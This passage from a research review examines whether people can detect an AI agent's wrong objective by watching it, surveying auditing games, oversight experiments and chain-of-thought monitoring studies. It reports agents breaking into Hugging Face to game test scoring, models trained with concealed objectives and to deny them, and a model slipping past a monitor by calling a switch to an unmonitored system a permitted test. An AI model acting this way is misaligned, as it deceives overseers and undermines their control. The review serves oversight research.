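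For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the checklist and linked each item to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong, and people could use the web freely.

With the new display, accuracy rose from 72.9% to 77.1%, or from 35 to 37 correct judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. Accuracy rose because they rejected two right answers with the old display and none with the new one. Catching an error took them 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was also higher, at 4.82 out of 7 compared with 3.64.

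Their approval was still some evidence that an answer was right. With the new display, they accepted every right answer and 11 of the 24 wrong ones. At those rates, if 10% of all answers are wrong, about 5% of the accepted answers are wrong.

### Looking only where the agent looks

One experiment came close to testing whether people catch an agent's errors just by watching it. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites, each containing one "dark pattern", a design that manipulates users into choices they might not otherwise make. An example is a box already ticked to share the user's data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks on these sites themselves and watched recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing the other eight. The agent's written plan appeared beside the recording. Viewers could pause the recording, or skip the rest of it to show that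 they disagreed with the agent. The researchers hadn't told anyone that the study was about dark patterns.

In 10 of the 16 tasks, people avoided the dark pattern more often when watching the agent. They avoided it equally often in four and less often in two. The paper reports 14 improvements because it counts the four ties. Some of the improvement came from the agent, Operator, which in an earlier test on its own had avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The person's decision mattered most in those five, where the results were mixed.

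| Dark pattern | Avoided when working alone | Avoided when watching the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful option selected in advance | 33% | 80% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 25% | 50% |
| Important information disguised | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

About 11 people did each task in each way, so one person's choice moves these figures by roughly nine points.

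Viewers often protected themselves without knowing what was wrong. They stopped the agent when it did something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling through them. People were slightly less aware of manipulation when watching the agent than when working alone, reporting that they noticed none in 66% of cases compared with 59%.

Tang and colleagues attribute this to narrowed attention. Four people said they had looked only at the item the agent picked. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones". This is a serious loss for someone trying to infer an agent's goal, because the options the agent passes over are also evidence, as the ignored gap in the wall was in the maze experiments.

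Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent acted as it did. One assumed that it had bought the cheapest product. In the same researchers' tests of other agents, GPT-4o's stated reason for one choice was that the item was the first at a reasonable price. If the first reasonably priced item is also the cheapest, both rules lead to the same purchase, and a viewer who never looks at the rest of the page can't see where they would differ.

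The recordings also couldn't have shown whether an agent had noticed the box already ticked to share data. Two of the other agents wrote in their reasoning that they had seen it and would leave it alone, but on video they would have looked just like an agent that hadn't noticed it.

### Which of a thousand steps deserves a look?

Nobody can check every step of a long trace, so an overseer has to pick out the few choices that matter. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this skill in eight AI models rather than in people. Their results still give some idea of how hard the task is for a reader who doesn't get tired.

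One part of their test uses 100 real sessions in which a programmer objected to a decision a coding agent had made by itself, such as deleting saved data during a clean-up. The model being tested reads the record up to the objection and must identify the decision the programmer should check. Two other AI models grade its answer from 0 to 1. The eight models scored between 0.26 and 0.51 with the plain record, and between 0.28 and 0.52 when the researchers first sorted the record into linked groups of related actions.

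Another part resembles the silent defects. The researchers made 500 changes to software projects, each of which broke a documented behaviour while the existing tests still passed. With the plain files, the models scored from 0.13 to 0.69 on understanding what had changed.

On average, three of the models did worse on longer programming sessions. They pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time in the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the time in the longest third. A person reviewing a long session would also have to contend with boredom.

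From real sessions, the test includes only decisions that the user eventually objected to. It therefore leaves out the decisions users never noticed, which matter most for detecting a wrong objective.

### Is missing a bug like missing a wrong objective?

A silent defect, like a wrong objective, stays invisible until a situation exposes it. Viewers also seem likely to be as overconfident about an agent's objective as these programmers were about its code, since the viewers of game videos were overconfident too.

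People might detect a wrong objective more often than they caught the faults in these studies, because an objective influences everything an agent does, while a bug may appear only once, in one function. Someone who watched an agent through fifty tasks might notice that it always favoured the same supplier, even if no single purchase looked odd. None of these studies gave people the chance to spot such a pattern, because the faults had no common aim behind them.

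However, the programmers could run tests and compare the code against a list of requirements. An agent with a wrong objective may meet every written requirement for months. As an estimate for people who can only watch, 39% could therefore be too high or too low.

### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditing games come closer to the problem. One group of researchers secretly trains a language model to have a fault, and other people try to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in how training scored it. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In another 2025 game, by Taylor and colleagues, questioning models and reading their answers without looking inside them (black-box access) wasn't enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.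 Even black-box access goes well beyond watching, because the auditors choose the questions.

People can't replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead. They built 56 models by training each of 14 hidden behaviours into a language model in four different ways. The behaviours included flattering the user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and trying to make users emotionally attached. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

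The investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a second AI model to write many openings for the target model to continue. Tools for inspecting a model's internals helped less, and no tool added more than about two percentage points against the models that were hardest to audit.

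These figures are generous because nine wrong guesses were not penalised. The researchers also note that behaviours they trained in deliberately may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident.

One of the behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, an AI company. The model treated everyone else normally, so someone who watched it talk to ordinary customers, even for a year, would have seen nothing unusual. The investigator rarely discovered the behaviour through conversation, because it had no reason to say that it worked at Anthropic. But one of the tools got the model to write the user's side of a conversation, and the users it wrote said they came from Anthropic. The investigator followed this up and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs, on two versions of the model.

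The investigator sometimes missed a behaviour even after seeing evidence of it. Another model grew more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator read summaries that described exactly this but mistook it for flattery. A person with only a couple of possible goals in mind could easily make the same mistake.

### One break-in, several motives

Even when an agent's action is plainly wrong, its motive can be unclear. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported, based on OpenAI's account, that the agents did it to steal the solutions.

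The evaluation organisation METR later investigated, and its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Many were already convinced that their tasks were impossible, in which case a stolen solution would have been no use to them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary with the same title that some agents wanted solutions to particular tasks, while others wanted shared resources or login details.

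Any of these motives would explain the break-in. To tell them apart, METR relied on the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

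## What has to be added to watching?

METR relied on messages and written reasoning, which are one kind of addition to watching. A viewer may instead need to see the agent in different situations, or need help finding the few moments that matter. Most of these additions also require her to trust someone. Some work only if the agent cooperates, and others only if the person who selects or presents the evidence is honest and knows what the agent is doing.

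### Choosing the situations

If the intended objective and a wrong one would lead to the same behaviour in every situation an agent meets, the remedy is to build a situation where the behaviour would differ. In CoinRun, on the assumptions used earlier, putting the coin behind the character raises the likelihood ratio for each step towards the wall from 1 to about 7.4. A tester who can move the coin also doesn't have to watch hundreds of ordinary levels waiting for one that distinguishes the two objectives.

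But she will move the coin only if she suspects that its position matters. Suppose she gives "get the coin" a probability of 85%, "go to the wall" 10% and "get anything yellow" 5%. She moves the coin, and the agent goes after it every time. This practically rules out the wall and raises the coin goal to 94% and the yellow goal to 6%. The yellow goal becomes more likely because an agent pursuing anything yellow would also go after a yellow coin. She would need a level with a yellow object that isn't a coin to tell these two goals apart, and she has no reason to build one until she thinks of the yellow goal.

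Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe a partial solution based on regret, the gap between the agent's score in a level and the best possible score. During training, an automated designer searches for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent practises on them. A mouse that heads for the corner loses most when the cheese is somewhere else, so the designer tends to find such levels even without any information about the corner. The researchers prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score after training is within ε of the best possible, for any mix of the levels the designer could have chosen. Existing methods only approximate this. Agents trained with these methods still learned the wrong goal in some cases, but less often than agents with ordinary training.

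A tester could use the same search to decide which levels to watch. She would still have to look at what the agent does in them, since a level that is too hard for the agent also produces high regret. The search also needs a score that is correct in the unusual levels it finds. The search would not have exposed the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the object, because the score was the evaluators' approval, which the hand received.

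None of this requires the agent's help, but the agent does have to act in the test as it would anywhere else. An agent that recognises tests and behaves well in them will pass even if it has learned the wrong objective.

### A driving test for objectives

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for an alignment test that, like a driving test, would work for any agent with a small, fixed set of questions. They count an agent as aligned if its policy is the best possible under the tester's reward function.

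They assume that the reward for a situation is a weighted sum of features, such as the colour of the square the agent is standing on. If the agent prefers route B to route A, its weights w must satisfy:

w · (Φ(B) − Φ(A)) > 0

Φ adds up the features along a route. For example, if two routes are the same except that one has two fewer white squares, an agent that prefers that route must give white squares a negative weight. Each answer rules out some possible weights, and the test is complete when all the remaining weights would lead to the right behaviour. In one small grid world, the tester's rewards are 50 for a green square, −1 for a white one and −50 for a blue one, which is water. Two questions are enough here, one to check that the agent prefers going to green over wandering across more white squares, and one to check that it prefers crossing white squares to crossing blue ones.

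The guarantee holds for a rational agent, meaning one that always picks the best action for some reward function, but only if that function uses the same features as the tester's. The agent must also answer truthfully. An agent that had learned to please testers could answer both questions correctly and then walk into the water.

A tester who can see only actions can't verify an agent exactly, because an agent that did the right thing in some situation might not do it again. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three rules of thumb for choosing the situations in which to check the agent's move. The most accurate, borrowed from research on teaching machines, picks the routes from which a learner could infer the most about the tester's reward function. It was nearly perfect in random grid worlds. In a simulated driving task, where the agent stated preferences between routes, the best tests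 built from a simulated person's preferences were 100% accurate, and one needed only six questions. A test built from real people's preferences in a small pilot was 72% accurate.

A pass applies only to the environment in which the agent took the test. By this definition, an agent that runs to the wall is perfectly aligned in any CoinRun level where the coin is at the wall. Brown and colleagues also prove that a tester who could build any environment would need just two to check a rational agent, to within a chosen margin, for every environment with the same situations and the same reward function. But she would have to know what the agent would do in every situation in both environments, and a few recordings don't show that.

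### Examples that teach an objective

People who can't run tests have to rely on recordings, and someone has to choose which recordings to show them. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that chooses examples of a simulated car's driving to help people predict what the car will do in traffic they haven't seen.

The car drives on a three-lane motorway with one other vehicle, in any of 21,216 scenarios. Its reward is again a weighted sum, here of features such as distance from the other vehicle, acceleration and turning. The program knows the true weights, θ*, and looks for the scenarios E₁ to Eₙ that maximise:

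P(θ* | the car's routes in E₁, …, Eₙ)

It starts with the most informative scenario and adds others one at a time, up to ten, for as long as they help. A scenario where the car must merge either in front of another vehicle or behind it is much better than an empty road, where a reckless car and a cautious one would both drive straight on.

The program also needs a model of how viewers draw conclusions. A perfect reasoner would reject every set of weights for which the car's route was not exactly the best one. For her, a single example was enough to rule out all the alternatives. Real people can't judge routes that finely, so the researchers tried more forgiving models. In some, the viewer rejects a set of weights only if it would have produced a clearly different route. In others, she never rejects it outright but finds it less likely the more the routes differ:

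P(route | θ) ∝ exp(−λ·d)

Here d is the difference between the route she saw and the best route for θ, and λ sets how much that difference matters to her. The researchers measured d by the reward lost, by the physical distance between the routes, or by whether the two routes followed the same broad strategy.

They compared these models using answers from 161 people. After watching the examples, participants predicted which of four routes the car would take in each of six new scenarios and rated their confidence. Confidence raised their score when they were right and lowered it when they were wrong. The model that uses physical distance and rejects weights outright produced the best results. People taught with its examples did significantly better than people who saw only the perfect reasoner's single example, but not significantly better than people who saw eight scenarios picked at random.

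The reason was gaps in what people had seen. Those who had watched the car merge in front of another vehicle, but never behind one, seemed to expect it always to merge in front. They did worse on those scenarios than people who had seen no merging. When the researchers made the program include every strategy, its examples worked better than random ones, but the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). The number of examples made almost no difference.

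This is good evidence that selection matters and that a one-sided selection can be worse than none. But the method is limited as a way of exposing a wrong objective, because someone has to give the program θ* before it can choose any recordings. A developer who mistakenly believes his agent is pursuing coins would enter "coins" and get recordings that lead people to believe the same thing. A dishonest developer could do this on purpose, using only genuine footage.

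### Summaries of critical moments

Another kind of summary relies on the agent's own estimates, so nobody has to state its objective. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2019) describes Highlights, a system that Amir and Amir developed in 2018. It picks important moments by how far apart the agent's estimates of its actions are, much as Septon and colleagues' algorithm did. People judged which of three Pac-Man agents with different amounts of training played better, and those who watched Highlights clips were more accurate than those who saw other kinds of summary. But they were judging skill, which viewers are fairly good at anyway.

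Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, use a similar rule. A situation s is critical if the best action is worth much more than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

The user chooses the threshold t. On an empty motorway, a car can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but it has to brake when the vehicle in front brakes hard. Someone who sees that a car treats an empty pedestrian crossing as critical learns that the car has learned something wrong, and may decide not to ride in it.

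In the first experiment, 72 people judged a program that played Pong. Some read only that it won 95% of its games. Others saw a set of critical situations with the program's move in each. The researchers put each set together by hand, with at most one error per set. A wrong move sharply reduced people's trust, but leaving out a critical situation or including an unnecessary one did not measurably reduce it. People who saw a faultless set also remained wary, and almost half said they would take over in critical situations like the ones they had just watched the program handle.

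If people overlook omissions, these summaries could hide a wrong objective. Whether a CoinRun agent turns back after passing a coin matters a great deal to its designers. For an agent that has learned to ignore coins, turning back is just a detour, and its estimates may differ no more there than anywhere else on the level. A summary based on those estimates could therefore leave out the clip that would reveal the wrong objective. One of the rules of thumb that Brown and colleagues tested avoids this by using the tester's reward function, instead of the agent's, to work out which situations are critical. It would include the moment when the agent passes the coin, although it produced many redundant questions.

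The agent doesn't have to cooperate in making these summaries. The viewer does have to trust whoever extracts its estimates and cuts the video.

### Correcting the viewer's expectations

A viewer can misread even the right evidence because she expects the agent to think as she does. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested whether well-chosen examples could correct this expectation. The AI in the study classified photographs, so the study is about judgements and not goals.

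Participants saw a photograph and two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which label the AI had chosen. The AI was wrong in two-thirds of the cases. One group saw only the photograph and the labels. Another also saw two example photographs for each label, along with saliency maps. The researchers chose the examples by Bayesian teaching. They used a second neural network as a stand-in for the human learner and picked the examples most likely to lead it to the AI's actual answer.

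| What people had to predict | Photograph and labels only (76 people) | With examples and maps (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's correct answers | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| The AI's mistakes | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All answers | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without help, people mostly predicted that the AI would give the same answer they would, especially for familiar things, where the right answer was obvious to them. When they saw the examples and maps, they foresaw more of the AI's mistakes.

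However, they also predicted more mistakes that the AI hadn't made. People in the first group were 2.2 times as likely to predict a mistake when the AI had made one as when it hadn't, compared with 2.1 times in the second group. So the explanations seem to have made people more willing to suspect the AI, but hardly any better at telling when it was wrong. Whether that helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, the explanations would lower people's accuracy from 80% to 75%, although people would catch more of the AI's mistakes.

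Across all 631 participants, the maps made people better at predicting the AI's mistakes. Helpful examples made them better at predicting its correct answers but had no significant effect on how well they predicted its mistakes.

Being more suspicious could still help someone who assumes that an agent has the objective she intended. But the examples came from a procedure that already had the AI's answer. Correcting a viewer's belief about an objective in the same way would require a presenter who knows the real objective and wants her to know it too.

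### Signals from inside the agent

The "Insight" signal that Hilpert and colleagues propose, to show viewers when an exploring robot is learning, is a moving average of the size of its recent prediction errors:

Insight_t = (|δ_{t−1}| + |δ_{t−2}| + … + |δ_{t−N}|) / N

δ_t = r_t + γ·Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) − Q(s_t, a_t)

The prediction error δ is the reward the agent has received, plus its discounted estimate of future reward, minus what it had expected. N, the number of recent steps in the average, was five in the simulation.

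In the simulated cleaning task, breaking a vase produced a much larger signal than finding dirt or reaching the exit. After the robot's behaviour settled, the signal continued in shrinking waves, because the robot was still revising its estimates. A teacher who saw this could tell that the robot was still learning, although the researchers haven't yet tested whether people understand the signal.

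The signal shows how much the agent is learning but not what it is learning. The formula uses the absolute value of each error, so an agent that predicts no reward and gets 1 point produces the same signal as one that predicts 1 point and gets nothing. More importantly, in CoinRun's ordinary levels the agent gets the reward as it reaches both the coin and the wall, so the signal would be the same whichever one it was learning to pursue. Hilpert and colleagues suggest that more teaching is of limited use once the signal has faded and the behaviour is what the teacher wants. An agent that has learned to head for the wall meets both conditions. The signal would jump if somebody moved the coin, since the agent would reach the wall and get no reward, but then the viewer could also see it run past the coin.

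Saliency maps highlight parts of the scene, and they helped students notice that a Breakout agent was relying on hint pixels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) warns that they also encourage explanations nobody can check. One popular explanation is that Breakout agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. A map that highlights the area around the tunnel seems to confirm this. The researchers mirrored the bricks, and then the bricks, ball and paddle together. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the highlighted area should have moved with the tunnel. The pattern changed instead, so the map had not shown that the agent had learned to do this.

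They also collected 46 claims that other researchers had based on saliency maps. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with more direct experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is hard to think of an observation that would prove this wrong. Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing each one by changing the game. The tester still has to choose situations, but now has a better idea of which ones to choose.

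### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. When it accurately reflects why the model acts, it can reveal a motive that no single action would.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how much reading a model's reasoning adds to watching its actions, using tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025). One model carried out a task, and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about it, such as whether a planted hint had influenced an answer, which steps a solution had used, or whether the first model had tried to cheat on a programming task. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final answers. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability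 of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap in models that pass their input through the same layers several times. In some examples, the reasoning linked the answer to a hint, but the final answer didn't mention the link.

All these monitors were AI models, so the results don't show how much people would gain. But they suggest that actions alone leave out much of what a careful reader would want to know.

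When OpenAI told the models to carry out sabotage and hide it, the order reversed, and monitors that saw the actions caught significantly more of it than monitors that saw only the reasoning. A purpose-built monitor that saw both caught almost all of it. This makes sense because a model that leaves sabotage out of its reasoning still has to act to carry it out. Even so, Astra got one case past such a monitor by presenting the switch to an unmonitored system as a permitted test.

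Reading the reasoning depends on the agent's cooperation more than any other addition does, because the agent writes the evidence itself. That evidence can mislead even if the agent doesn't lie. When health questions included a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning read as though it had reached them independently. Astra is also better than earlier models at shaping its reasoning on request, for example by alternating capital and small letters throughout. When reasoning of similar length was compared, Astra followed such requests 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This ability could help Astra disguise its reasoning, but OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in ordinary-looking text.

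Astra's reasoning was less informative to monitors than its predecessor's, mostly because it was shorter. Its actions were more informative, but the reasons were not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better partly because it hid them more clumsily.

In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) want AI developers to publish five measures of how well monitoring a model's reasoning works. One is the gap between monitors that can read the reasoning and monitors that see only actions. If the gap shrinks, either the reasoning has become less useful or monitors have got better at interpreting actions. Davies and Bearman found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of the five measures, but none had published them all. Outsiders also cannot check most of the figures,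 because they rarely see the raw reasoning.

### Does convincing evidence have to be behaviour?

Even as other methods improve, watching may remain just as important. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* considers what would persuade a company to do something costly, such as withdrawing a model. Suppose researchers have trained a detector to report truthfully what a model expects to happen, and its output indicates that a planned action would have terrible results and that this is unlikely to be an accident. The essay argues that this warning probably wouldn't be enough if nobody could see how the action would cause harm, even after an explanation and even if the detector had strong theory and experiments behind it. To convince most people, the evidence has to rest at least partly on behaviour they can understand.

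This is a forecast about how people would react, and the essay offers no experiment to support it. People already act on some evidence they can't interpret themselves, such as blood tests, but those tests have a long record of being right about illnesses that later became obvious. A detector for hidden objectives would need a similar record. The essay accepts that a model's private reasoning could be convincing in a similar way, if it looked malign and also predicted what the model went on to do. Weaker evidence is also useful, according to the essay, because staff who believe it can take more precautions, and a company could commit in advance to respond if a detector gives a certain result.

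If Redwood Research is right, the other methods are mainly useful for finding something worth watching. In CoinRun, for example, Langosco and colleagues found that a visible coin made no difference to the network's estimate of future reward. That finding would puzzle most people, but a tester would know from it to move the coin, and anyone can understand a recording of the agent running past the coin.

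The tester has to be careful about how hard she searches, because according to the essay, enough searching might make any model look misaligned. If she tries a million strange levels and shows only the one where the agent ignored the coin, an agent with the right objective might have failed there too, in which case the likelihood ratio would again be close to 1. Her audience needs to know how many levels she tried and how an agent with the right objective does in the one she chose, so they also depend on her honesty.

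Some harmful actions may also be too subtle or complex for people to recognise, even if an AI system helps explain them. The essay concedes that a misaligned AI could then take such actions without leaving evidence that would convince people.
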